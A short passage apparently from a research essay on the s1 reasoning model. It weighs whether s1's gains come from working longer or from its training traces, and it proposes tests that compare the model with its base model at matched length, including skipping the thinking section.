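| Its ability to catch errors | The tuned model fixes more planted mistakes and spoils fewer correct solutions. |

For s1, the direct evidence on the first possibility is Wu's test, in which the base model gained little from being made to continue. The test should be repeated with enough continuations to match s1's length and with a prompt that encourages careful work. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) suggests another check. It gave reasoning models a finished thinking section, so they went straight to a written solution. At the same token budget, this worked better than letting them think and cutting them off. If s1 still beat its base model when both skipped the long reasoning and wrote equally short solutions, the traces must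 have improved something besides how long s1 works.
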